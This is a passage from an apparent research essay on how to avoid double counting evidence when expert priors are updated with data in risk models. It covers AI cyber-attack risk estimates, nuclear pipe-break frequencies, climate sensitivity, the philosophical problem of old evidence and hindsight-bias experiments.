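So far the repeated evidence has mostly been identical, but evidence can overlap without being the same. If an expert already knows y₁ and then learns y₂, the correct update is

$$p(\theta \mid y_1, y_2) \;\propto\; p(\theta \mid y_1)\; p(y_2 \mid \theta, y_1).$$

The last term is the probability of the new evidence given both the parameter θ and what the expert already knows. Analysts often replace it with p(y₂ | θ), which is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once θ is known.

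If y₂ is identical to y₁, the last term is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change. But identical evidence can be hard to recognise. The 55% and 48% that SaferAI reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both come from the same 20 solved tasks, divided by 37 for the first figure and 42 for the second (the benchmark's online repository contains two more tasks than the original paper). Someone who found the two figures in different documents could easily mistake them for the results of separate evaluations.

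Derived evidence comes from a common source, as when a company report, several news stories and an incident database all describe one attack. A story that only repeats the company's account adds no information about θ. An independent investigation might add some, for example by confirming that the attack happened or showing that AI played a smaller part than the company claimed. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining diverse sources because industry reports may exaggerate some threats, but this works only if the sources don't all trace back to the same report.

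Duplicate reports can distort an estimated yearly rate more than double counting a whole dataset. In the earlier example of three incidents in two years, using the full dataset twice raised the estimate from 0.83 a year to 1.0. If a database instead lists each incident twice under different names, the incident count doubles over the same two years, and the estimate rises to 1.33. If the duplication continues, the estimate will approach twice the true rate as more data come in.

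Correlated evidence is partly new. Cybench and BountyBench contain different tasks, so a system's score on one doesn't fix its score on the other. But both could mislead in the same direction, for instance if a system does better on self-contained tasks than against a defended network. If two equally precise measurements have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

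independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, two benchmarks are worth about 1.3, and with a correlation of 0.8 about 1.1. An analyst who counts them as two is overconfident, but one who ignores the second benchmark loses some information.

The true correlation is unknown. Murray and colleagues compared the estimates LLM-simulated experts made using each benchmark and found that they differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the simulated experts are consistent, but it also suggests that a second benchmark would add little to those experts' estimates. Human experts may have already allowed for some of the overlap, because the modellers encourage them to infer a system's wider abilities from the hardest task it can solve.

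Using one score to estimate several parameters is not double counting if the parameters are separate quantities. For example, a Cybench score can inform both the chance of getting into a network and the chance of moving around inside it. But the errors in the two estimates will be related, because if Cybench makes a system look more dangerous than it is, both will be too high. The workshop paper notes that most current models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, and that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs whose correlation someone would have to consider.

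Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models of the same risk, and argue that agreement between them should increase confidence. The size of that increase should depend on what the models share. Two models with different structures can agree because both are right, or because both rely on the same benchmark and the same few experts.

### Why ignorance is not a remedy

Modellers could not avoid double counting by finding experts who know nothing about the data because, as the workshop paper puts it, "without any prior data to calibrate on, experts struggle to give informed judgments". The paper divides the inputs to risk models into experimental data such as benchmarks, historical data such as incident reports, and expert judgement, which depends on the other two. It favours combining all three, but considers how to do so an open problem.

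The three inputs therefore can't be treated as separate sources. An expert's estimate already reflects some of the experimental and historical data, so a modeller who adds all three will count part of that data twice. The paper's research priorities include better reporting of evaluations and ways to combine the results of several models, but not this overlap.

Removing the experts' knowledge of evaluations would also defeat much of the purpose of asking them. Benchmarks don't measure how a real attack would unfold against defenders who respond, and the workshop paper describes elicitation as partly a way to fill this gap. An expert can fill it only if she knows what the benchmark tested and how AI systems performed on it.

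Some of the paper's suggestions for maintaining models could add to the overlap. It recommends using historical data both to build a model and to check its predictions against the past, but the check is too easy if the same incidents are used for both. It also suggests comparing a model's estimates with the results of uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people perform a task, before adding those results to the model. The comparison is harmless by itself, but if modellers adjust their estimates to fit the results and then add the results as data, they count the same evidence twice.

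Most participants agreed that modellers should update a model when the evidence changes substantially, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or an important evaluation. These are also the events experts are most likely to have heard about. A modeller who asks experts for new estimates after such an event and also enters the event as data will count it twice.

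## How have nuclear and climate analysts handled the problem?

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the frequency of rare accidents from limited operating records. Climate scientists similarly must estimate how much the planet will warm from the history of a single planet. In both fields, the people who know enough to give a useful prior already know most of the data.

### One plant and the rest of its industry

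A risk assessment of a nuclear plant requires failure rates for hundreds of pumps, valves and other parts, but a single plant seldom has enough failures to estimate them. Analysts therefore start from an industry-wide distribution and update it with the plant's own record. The US handbook for these calculations is NUREG/CR-6823 (2003), and guidelines from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2013), refer analysts to it. In one EPRI example, a cooling-water pump stops while running. The industry prior for the rate of such failures is Gamma(1.655, 364,900), with time in hours, and the plant has had one failure in 130,000 hours. Updating on that record raises the mean rate from about 4.5 to about 5.4 failures per million hours.

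This is correct if the industry figures leave out that plant's failure. They often include it, because the industry database collects its records from the same plants. EPRI warns that the overlap can make the result look more certain than it should, but considers the effect negligible in most cases, except when the industry data are sparse or come mainly from the plant in question.

The size of the pool explains why. Suppose all plants share one failure rate and the industry prior is a plain tally of their records. If the tally covers 100 plants with 130,000 hours each, entering one plant's single failure again raises the estimate by less than 1%. If the tally covers only the 364,900 hours in EPRI's example, and the plant supplied 130,000 of them, the update puts the estimate 18% above the correct answer, which is the prior mean of 4.5.

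In practice plants differ, and the prior may describe how failure rates vary from plant to plant. NRC's *Evidence and Estimation*, a set of course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends using that variation as the prior for the plant of interest. An exact calculation would leave the plant out when estimating the variation. For plant i among m plants,

$$p(\theta_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_m) \;\propto\; p(\theta_i \mid y_{-i})\; p(y_i \mid \theta_i),$$

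where $y_{-i}$ stands for the records of all the other plants. A database can do this because someone can delete a row and run the calculation again. An expert can't delete a plant from her memory so easily.

EPRI also tells analysts to check whether the posterior differs greatly from the prior, since a large difference can reveal a bad prior or faulty data. This check will rarely catch double counting, because a prior that already contains the plant's record will tend to agree with that record.

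### The experts who knew the pipe-break record

The clearest nuclear example concerns pipe breaks that start a loss-of-coolant accident by letting water escape from the system that cools the reactor core. US rules required emergency cooling that could handle even a complete break of the largest pipe, and the NRC wanted to know whether the rules could reasonably be based on a smaller break. It could not answer this from the operating record alone because large breaks are so rare.

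An earlier study for the NRC had estimated the frequency of small breaks by updating figures from a 1975 reactor safety study, because no more small breaks had occurred. For the new estimates, Tregoning, Abramson and Scott ran an expert elicitation, published in 2008 as NUREG-1829. It drew on operating experience, calculations of how cracks grow in pipes, and knowledge of how plants are designed and run. The experts were supposed to know the operating record, so their answers were already posteriors that took it into account.

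Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, turned these answers into inputs for the NRC's risk models. They fitted a Gamma(0.382, 195.2) distribution for the frequency of small breaks at pressurised water reactors, the more common US type, with time measured in years of reactor operation (reactor-years). Its mean is about one break in 510 reactor-years. They also had a database for 1988 to 2007, which showed no small breaks at these reactors in 1,179 reactor-years.

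Eide and colleagues updated the prior on only the 252.1 reactor-years from 2004 to 2007, rather than all 1,179, because the elicitation had run from 2003 to February 2004 and the experts' knowledge went up to about 2003. The table compares their result with some alternatives. The third and fifth rows are new calculations from their figures.

| Estimate for small breaks | Distribution | Mean frequency |
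|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | Gamma(0.382, 195.2) | 1 in 510 reactor-years |
| Experts, updated on 2004–2007 | Gamma(0.382, 447.3) | 1 in 1,170 |
| Experts, updated on 1988–2007 | Gamma(0.382, 1,374.2) | 1 in 3,600 |
| Record for 1988–2007 alone | Gamma(0.5, 1,179) | 1 in 2,360 |
| Experts, updated on 1988–2007 with one 1991 leak counted as a break | Gamma(1.382, 1,374.2) | 1 in 990 |

Using the whole record would have made the estimate about three times too low. The estimate would have been lower than one based on the record alone, even though the experts thought the record understated the risk.

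The experts had raised their estimates above what past experience indicated because a form of corrosion cracking had begun to appear in these reactors. If the break rate was rising, the low number of breaks before 2003 was weak evidence about the future rate. An analyst who counted those years again would have overruled the experts on a point where their judgement added information that the data lacked.

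The effective sample size could have misled him into concluding that the experts had absorbed only a fifth of the record and adding the rest. The fitted prior is worth 195 reactor-years, while the experts knew of about 927 in the database for 1988 to 2003 alone. But much of the gap could reflect a deliberate decision to discount old data, along with disagreement among the experts and the choice of distribution. The same ambiguity arose with the security researcher who treated ten similar attempts as five.

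The last row of the table depends on how one leak in 1991 is classified. It averaged about 80 gallons a minute but briefly reached about 130, above the threshold of 100 for a small break. NUREG-1829 counted it as a small break, to be cautious, while the database classed the same leak as something smaller. If it had been included as a small break, double counting would have made the estimate slightly too high instead of much too low.

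The cut-off was approximate, since the elicitation ended two months into 2004. At the average rate for those four years, two months is about ten reactor-years, and omitting them would change the mean by only about 2%. A rough date was good enough because the new data built up steadily and no break fell near the boundary.

Eide and colleagues updated the estimate for medium-sized breaks in the same way, but it fell only from 1.52 to 1.35 per 10,000 reactor-years, because that prior carried as much weight as about 2,000 reactor-years of data. They also suggested that the original expert distributions might suit plants especially prone to the cracking better than the updated ones. The dating did not solve every problem. Both of these priors are very skewed gamma distributions, and EPRI's later guidelines warn that updating such a prior, for example one with a shape parameter below 0.5, on a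 record with no failures can give unrealistic results at the low end.

### Updating the same estimates twenty years later

The NRC returned to NUREG-1829 when it was considering more highly enriched reactor fuel. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) treated the experts' answers as what was known in 2004. They looked mainly at large pipes, which almost never break, so twenty more years without a break would have taught them little. They therefore studied precursors, such as cracks and small leaks, that could lead to a break.

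They built a prior for the rate of precursors from US experience between 1970 and 2004 and updated it with experience from 2005 to mid-2024. They then needed the chance that a precursor leads to a break of a given size. To get it, they divided the break frequency from the experts' answers by the precursor rate known in 2004. In outline,

$$\text{new break frequency} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{experts' break frequency in 2004}}{\text{precursor rate in 2004}} \times \text{updated precursor rate}.$$

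Suppose the experts' answers implied one break in a million years and the 2004 rate was one precursor in a thousand years. One precursor in a thousand would then lead to a break. If the updated rate is one precursor in ten thousand years, the new break frequency is one in ten million years. (The real calculation used whole distributions.)

The experts had already taken the old cracks and leaks into account, so multiplying their estimate by the full precursor record would have counted that record twice. Dividing by the 2004 rate removes the old record from their estimate, to the extent that they had scaled their answers to it, and the updated rate includes it once.

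The new frequencies for breaks equivalent to a hole of about seven inches or more were at least ten times lower than those in NUREG-1829. Sallaberry and colleagues credit better materials, changes in water chemistry, more inspections and treatments that reduce stress in the welds. The old record therefore partly described conditions that no longer existed. The team's prior kept the average of the old record but gave it little weight, so the newer data could change the estimate. The method also assumes that a precursor is as likely to lead to a break now as the experts thought in 2004, and there is hardly any direct evidence to test that.

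### A prior that can't read the news

Analysts use published scoring methods to estimate how often operators make mistakes. One method, SPAR-H, estimates the probability of error in a task from the conditions in which people perform it. Groth, Smith and colleagues, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, proposed updating these probabilities with results from control-room simulators. Their case study used simulator data from the Halden Reactor Project.

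SPAR-H gives a single error probability, so the analysts had to choose a distribution around it. They used a beta distribution with a first parameter of 0.5 and a mean equal to the SPAR-H figure. If SPAR-H gives an error probability of 1%, the prior is Beta(0.5, 49.5), which is equivalent to half an error in fifty attempts. If crews then made one error in ten simulated attempts, the posterior would be Beta(1.5, 58.5), with a mean of 2.5%. Counting those attempts twice would raise the mean to about 3.6%, so a prior this weak does little to limit the effect of double counting.

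Groth and colleagues require the prior to represent knowledge independent of the data collection. A published method such as SPAR-H can meet this requirement more easily than an expert can, because it gives the same number for the same inputs before and after an experiment. No experiment run after its publication can have influenced the method. An older experiment would be a problem only if the method's developers had used it, which their documentation could show.

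The analyst still has to describe the conditions. If he knows that crews struggled with a task in the simulator, he may rate the conditions as worse than he otherwise would, and the results then enter the prior through his ratings. Groth and colleagues add that the same procedure could update expert judgements, and they note elsewhere that experts can do Bayesian inference in their heads. If an expert has already taken the Halden results into account this way, the formal update adds no new evidence.

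### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Nobody can observe it directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the climate has not settled. Scientists infer it from the physics of clouds and other processes, from the warming since the nineteenth century, and from past climates such as the last ice age. In the simplest model, it equals the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, divided by a feedback parameter, which is the extra heat the Earth sheds to space per degree of warming.

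An expert's prior for climate sensitivity can easily include the evidence later used to update it. A climate scientist knows roughly how much the planet has warmed and has read estimates of sensitivity based on that warming. If she says that a sensitivity of 6°C is unlikely, the temperature record may be one of her reasons. If so, updating her distribution on that record counts the warming twice. The organisers cannot solve this by waiting for new data, as the pipe analysts did, because a few more years add little to a record of more than a century.

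One response is to use a prior that contains almost no expert knowledge. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) report in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* that most explicitly Bayesian studies used a uniform prior, which treats every sensitivity up to some limit, often 10°C, as equally likely. Its supporters argued that it represented ignorance. Annan and Hargreaves reply that a prior uniform in the feedback parameter has just as good a claim to represent ignorance, and that the Bayesian framework contains no state of pure ignorance.

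Over the range Annan and Hargreaves use for both priors, the one uniform in sensitivity gives a 42% chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C before any data come in, while the one uniform in feedback gives about 3%. Neither double counts the temperature record, but each implies a strong claim about high sensitivities that few scientists would make deliberately.

As a third option they offer the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, and set its median at 5°C. They argue that it doesn't rule out high values in advance. They also argue that if sensitivity has this kind of distribution, so does the feedback parameter, so the choice between the two scales matters less. It still gives a 44% chance that sensitivity is more than 6°C and a 30% chance that it is more than 10°C. A prior that broad can't reflect much of the temperature record, so double counting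 is hardly a concern. But it also leaves out most of what physicists know about clouds and water vapour, which is a real drawback when the data are weak.

Annan and Hargreaves use a simple experiment to show the harm of ignoring prior knowledge. Someone times a stone dropped from the height of a man's head and gets 0.60 seconds, with a typical error of 0.25 seconds. If he ignores what he knows about people's heights, he must conclude that there is a 16% chance the man is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance he is over 3.5 metres. If he starts from the known distribution of men's heights, the measurement barely changes his estimate. Ignoring good prior knowledge makes the estimate far worse than counting such a weak measurement twice could.

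Annan and Hargreaves also found that researchers who never mention a prior may still have used one. Many published estimates of sensitivity come from informal calculations, and they worked out which prior would reproduce each result by Bayes' rule. Some of these hidden priors had odd properties that their users probably would not have chosen. (A similar calculation can recover a prior from the conclusions of a panel of climate experts.) Annan and Hargreaves recommend stating the prior and testing how much the result depends on it. This makes double counting easier to find but does not by itself prevent it, because the stated prior may still reflect the data.

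### Bringing the experts back in

More recent work gives expert priors a larger role. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, build on a major 2020 assessment to which both contributed. That assessment's main prior was uniform on the feedback parameter. Marvel and Webb recommend that future assessments ask experts for priors, so that judgement enters the calculation openly and in one place.

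They show why the calculation needs such knowledge. Feedbacks may have been different in the cold of the last ice age, so one of their models has a second parameter for that difference. With uniform priors on both parameters, the ice-age evidence still leaves substantial probability on values that most scientists would find absurd. An informed prior on either parameter removes much of that probability.

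Marvel and Webb say that priors can incorporate the results of other analyses, which may rest on the same observations as the update. One of their priors reflects the published literature on how feedbacks change with temperature. Some of that literature studies past climates, so it may overlap with the ice-age evidence used in the update. Their prior for the feedback parameter is easier to trace. It comes from the physics of individual processes and has a mean of −1.30 watts per square metre per degree and a standard deviation of 0.44. An analyst can update this prior on ice-age temperatures, as long as the physics isn't counted again as separate evidence.

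Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of double counting. One reconstruction of the ice age, combined with a uniform prior, puts the feedback parameter between 0.87 and 1.49 with 90% probability. Treating this evidence as a normal distribution and combining it once with the process prior gives a sensitivity between about 2.7 and 4.4°C. If experts had already made that update and the organisers then applied the ice-age evidence again, the range would shrink to about 2.9 to 4.1°C. The central estimate would barely move, but the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, which matters a great deal to anyone planning for severe warming, would drop from about 4% to about 1%.

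The choice of evidence can matter more than this. Marvel and Webb compare that reconstruction with the 2020 assessment's interpretation of the same ice age. With a uniform prior, the 90% range is 2.6 to 4.7°C using the reconstruction and 1.2 to 3.7°C using the assessment's interpretation. Double counting either one would make an analyst more confident in a result that conflicts in part with the other.

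### What carries over to AI

The pipe-break method is the easiest to copy. Analysts record when the experts gave their answers and update only on what happened afterwards. This worked well for Eide and colleagues because dozens of similar reactors kept running, so four years of new data made up 56% of the weight in their updated small-break estimate. An AI risk modeller who started from the earlier Gamma(2, 4) prior for yearly incidents and waited six months would give the new data a weight of only 11%, and by then attackers might be using a different AI system. New benchmark results arrive much faster than new incidents, but they are weaker evidence about real attacks.

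EPRI's reason for not worrying about overlap mostly doesn't apply to AI. It assumes a large pool of data in which one plant's record has little effect, but a single well-known incident or benchmark can make up a large share of what an expert knows about AI-enabled attacks. AI therefore fits EPRI's exception, where data are sparse and dominated by the cases the analyst wants to add.

Precursors, such as failed or interrupted attacks, look more promising. They are more common than successful attacks, and a model that splits an attack into steps can include them. A modeller could update the frequency of the early steps using events after the elicitation, and keep the experts' judgement of how often such attempts go on to cause serious harm. If the experts had given a figure for overall harm, he would have to divide it by the old frequency, as with the pipes. He would also have to assume that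 the later steps had not become easier, which is a much less safe assumption for AI than for steel pipes.

When everyone already knows the evidence, AI modellers are in a position closer to that of the climate scientists. They can use each kind of evidence in either the prior or the update, but not both. For example, they can ask experts for a prior based on how attackers work and leave the benchmark results for the update. The experts would then have to answer as if they had never seen those results.

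## Can experts say what they would believe without the evidence?

Experts can answer as if they had never seen the benchmark results only if there is some definite opinion they would hold without them. Philosophers have argued about this since 1980, and their arguments affect how an analyst should word the question. Psychologists have tested whether people can answer this way, and the results are mostly discouraging.

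### The problem of old evidence

Scientists often support a new theory with facts they already knew. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun moves slightly with each revolution. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Newton's theory could not explain all of this movement. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the rest, and physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory.

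Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid this. If a physicist is certain of the evidence E, her probability for it is 1. It is also 1 on the assumption that the theory T is true, so

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T).$$

Updating on E leaves the theory exactly as probable as before.

In the running example, the security researcher's 7% already reflects the ten failed attempts, so it shouldn't change when someone shows them to her again. But she can't tell from her present beliefs how much the failures affected that number. To find out, she needs another set of probabilities in which the result of the evaluation is still uncertain. The replies to Glymour differ mainly over where those probabilities come from.

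The difficulty here is that the analyst lacks the baseline prior. The likelihood is not a problem, because for any given chance of success, the binomial model gives ten straight failures the same probability whether or not anyone has seen them. Statisticians analyse old data all the time, and Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, holds that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

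### What she would have believed

One natural reply is to use the probabilities a person would have had without the evidence, E, a view the philosopher Colin Howson defended for many years. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) describe this as imagining E removed from what we know and asking how much learning it would then raise our confidence in the theory. An analyst who asks for a baseline prior after the expert has learned E is asking the expert to do the same.

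Glymour accepts that setting aside the evidence works for a coin. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, we judge its fairness using the probability that result had before the tosses, which is 3/8 for a fair coin. Mercury is harder because belief in the anomaly in its orbit grew over decades. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both used an approximation, so a mathematical error remained possible until 1912, when Doolittle reached nearly the same figure as Newcomb by a different method. A physicist in 1915 who wanted to know what he would have thought without the anomaly would have had to pick a date, and Glymour sees no principled way to choose one.

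AI risk models use evidence of both kinds. The researcher's evaluation is like the coin, because she already had an opinion before it came out. Cybench scores are more like Mercury. They have accumulated since 2024, one AI system at a time, and many experts formed their views of AI hacking as the scores came out.

Taking the question literally can also produce strange answers. Eva and Hartmann quote Ellery Eells, who objected that without the evidence a person might never have thought of the hypothesis, or might be dead if the evidence had once saved her life. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* borrows an example from Patrick Maher, in which an author believes that her work's popularity is a sign of its importance, but would not think so if she didn't know it was popular. The beliefs she would have had without that knowledge are therefore a poor guide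 to what it supports for her now.

The security researcher could have a similar problem. If she imagines a world in which the laboratory never ran its evaluation, she might infer that nobody there considered the AI system dangerous, and lower her estimate for that reason. It would be better to ask her to set aside the ten results and hold everything else fixed.

Howson himself eventually gave up the counterfactual reply, for two reasons he gives in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017). First, known evidence is sometimes too entangled with the rest of a person's knowledge to remove cleanly. Second, if probabilities are supposed to express a person's actual beliefs, she contradicts herself by giving a known fact a probability below 1. The second reason shouldn't trouble an analyst much, because an expert can describe a hypothetical distribution without claiming to hold it. The first is more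 serious, because reading about the ten failures may have changed the researcher's mind about which defences work and which other AI systems to worry about. She could still keep those changes when she tries to set the failures aside.

### Learning what a known result implies

In 1983, Garber replied to Glymour that Einstein's confidence in relativity rose because he discovered that it implied Mercury's already known motion. To allow for such discoveries, Garber dropped the usual assumption that a rational person already knows every logical truth.

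*A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) relaxes some of Garber's assumptions. A scientist may learn that a theory adequately explains the evidence even if the theory doesn't strictly imply it, and it also matters whether the theory's best rival explains the evidence. The paper gives four conditions under which learning that the theory explains the evidence makes the theory more probable. One is that the theory is more probable if it alone explains the evidence than if only its rival does.

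Howson's main objection is that Garber's account counts only the logical discovery, whereas Einstein and nearly all other physicists thought that Mercury's motion itself was strong evidence for relativity. Eva and Hartmann show that the newer version's four conditions still allow a theory to become less probable when someone learns that it explains the evidence and its rival doesn't. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the newer version and a similar solution by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated. Sprenger combined Garber's idea with Howson's, and Pregel (2023) objects that removing the evidence can't explain how someone who knew it all along became more confident.

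Even if Garber was wrong about what confirmed relativity, he described something that can easily happen in an elicitation. An expert may know a result for months before working out what it means for the question. Suppose the researcher has read about the ten failures, but realises only during the interview that they all occurred at the point the analyst's attack scenario depends on. She is right to lower her estimate then, even though she has no new data.

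Her overlap weight would therefore rise during the interview, so an analyst who measured it beforehand would get it wrong. Briefing material that explains what an evaluation implies could have the same effect on a whole panel.

### A prior that nobody ever held

Meacham surveys another approach, which replaces the missing opinion with an "ur-prior". This is a probability function that, when conditioned on all the evidence a person has at any given time, gives the beliefs she should hold then. Some philosophers identify it with her earliest beliefs, but those would be hard to find, and she may have had some evidence from the start. On another reading, the ur-prior represents her standards for judging evidence, and she need never have held it as an opinion.

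This allows a definition of the baseline prior that involves no history and no imaginary past. Writing u for the ur-prior and B for everything the researcher knows apart from the evaluation y,

$$p_0(\theta) = u(\theta \mid B), \qquad p(\theta \mid B, y) \propto u(\theta \mid B)\,p(y \mid \theta, B).$$

The analyst is now asking what B supports, so he has to say what B contains. This matters most when pieces of evidence overlap. An expert who sets aside Cybench but keeps BountyBench may find that her estimate hardly changes, even if she follows the instruction perfectly, because the two benchmarks provide much the same information. The analyst must then treat Cybench as adding little to BountyBench.

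Nobody can look up an expert's ur-prior. Two ur-priors could agree about everything given all her actual evidence and still disagree about what she should think without the evaluation. Howson later treated probability as a relation between a hypothesis and a stated body of information, so Mercury's motion can have a probability below 1 relative to the other physics of the time. This view has a similar weakness because, as he admits, it often leaves the prior imprecise.

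For Mercury, the imprecision hardly matters because the evidence was strong. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, a theory ends up above 99% whether it started at 5% or at 20%. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the same starting points lead to 21% and 56%. Evidence from AI evaluations is often closer in strength to the second case, so an imprecise prior leaves the final probability imprecise.

An analyst can still ask a meaningful question if he lists what the expert should set aside and what she should keep. Her answer could be fairly precise if she has to set aside only one recent evaluation, but she may be able to give only a wide range for years of benchmark results.

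### Asking people to ignore an outcome

People may be unable to answer the question even when it is clear. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people don't realise how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. They then think the event was more likely than it seemed beforehand.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments with students in Israel. Each student read a description of a real but unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. For some students, the description ended with a sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, so most of these sentences were false.

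The average probability of a British victory was 34% among English-speaking students who read no outcome and 57% among those who read that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

Some of that increase might be reasonable, since an event happening is evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff's second experiment ruled out this justification by telling 80 students the outcomes but asking them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average increase was still 9.2 points, which was not significantly different from the increase in the first experiment. Taken at face value, that difference means the instruction removed only about 15% of the effect.

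The results behind that average differed widely between events. For the Gurkha war, students told to ignore the outcome gave answers that were only about 1 point too high on average. For two cases about psychotherapy patients, their answers were about 13 and 14 points too high, compared with 12 and 9 points for students who weren't told to ignore the outcome. Fischhoff attributes the weaker result for the Gurkha war to sampling error. An analyst therefore couldn't correct an expert's answer by subtracting a standard amount.

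Knowing the outcome also changed how students read the rest of the description. According to one sentence, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read that the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for those who read no outcome. The students in the second experiment showed the same pattern, even though they were trying to ignore the result. Howson worried about this entanglement. If a known result changes how an expert interprets her other evidence, setting aside the result won't restore her earlier opinion.

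Asking experts what a less informed colleague would say may not avoid the problem, because people find this hard to judge. Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. In Fischhoff's third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher on average than those who didn't. They seem to have assumed that other people would see the case as they did.

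Experts may also misremember what they believed before they saw the evidence. Fischhoff describes an earlier study with Ruth Beyth in which people estimated, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were. Two weeks to six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An expert recalling what she thought before an evaluation could make the same mistake, which is one reason to have her write down her estimate in advance.

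### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they call small. This is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the average effect of 0.39 that Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found across 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*. With an effect of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

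Direct replications of Fischhoff's paper have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's database of replications lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed to replicate the bias, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen's team also replicated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 participants, and found an effect of 0.40. That study was about the results of scientific experiments, which are closer to AI evaluations than the colonial war in Fischhoff's paper is.

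None of this shows how a security specialist would handle an evaluation in her own field. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task can change the size of the bias, and a specialist may remember her earlier reasoning better than a student can imagine what his would have been. But the evidence gives little reason to assume she could completely remove the influence of a result she already knows.

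### What an instruction to ignore an evaluation can achieve

Suppose the analyst asks the security researcher to ignore the ten failures, and she does no better than Fischhoff's students did on average. Translated roughly, her overlap weight falls from 1 to 0.85, and she states about 7.4% instead of her baseline of 20%. The analyst thinks this is a prior that excludes the failures, so he updates it on all ten and gets 4.3%. The correct answer is 6.7%, so he would have been closer if he had used her 7.4% without updating it.

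Updating an expert's answer is better than leaving it alone only if her overlap weight is below about one half, so an expert who had fully absorbed the evaluation would have to remove at least about half of its influence. If she removes less, updating makes the estimate worse. Even if she removes all of it, the analyst only gets back to the estimate she would have given without the instruction. A judge who tells jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence relies on the same ability, but only the analyst then adds the evidence back in, so he counts twice whatever influence the expert failed to remove.

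Asking the expert how the result could have been different might help. Fischhoff suggests that people who know what happened may find it hard to imagine other outcomes. If so, the analyst could ask the researcher to explain how the AI system might have succeeded in several of the ten attempts before asking for her baseline. Fischhoff's experiments didn't test this, but they do give a reason to ask specifically for arguments against the known result. In the third experiment, students who knew the outcome gave more reasons for their answers than students in the first experiment who did not. Knowing the result may make it easier to find arguments that fit it. Even if the researcher found good arguments against the result and raised her estimate to 12%, the analyst would still need some way to tell how much of the evaluation's influence remained.

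## How can double counting be detected?

An analyst can't work out how far an evaluation influenced an expert by looking only at the estimate she gives. For almost any overlap weight w, some baseline prior would have led her to the same answer. Rearranging the earlier formula gives that baseline:

$$p_0(\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{p_s(\theta)}{p(y \mid \theta)^{w}}.$$

In the running example, the security researcher states Beta(1, 14) and the evaluation produced ten failures, so her baseline could be any Beta(1, 14 − 10w). The table shows four possibilities.

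| w | Baseline prior | Baseline mean | Correct posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 14) | 0.067 | Beta(1, 24) | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.100 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.050 |
| 1 | Beta(1, 4) | 0.200 | Beta(1, 14) | 0.067 |
| 1.3 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | Beta(1, 11) | 0.083 |

Four experts with these different histories would all give the analyst the same prior, but the correct final estimate for the last is twice that for the first. A better statistical test couldn't distinguish the four cases, because the prior and the data are the same in each.

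The stated prior puts an upper limit on w. In this example, if w were 1.4 or more, the baseline would no longer be a probability distribution. The limit is more useful for weak priors. If the researcher had stated Beta(1, 4) after reading about the ten failures, w would have to be below 0.4. A more precise estimate of w requires information beyond the stated distribution, such as what she had read, the reasons she gave, or how other experts answered.

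### Asking what the experts had read

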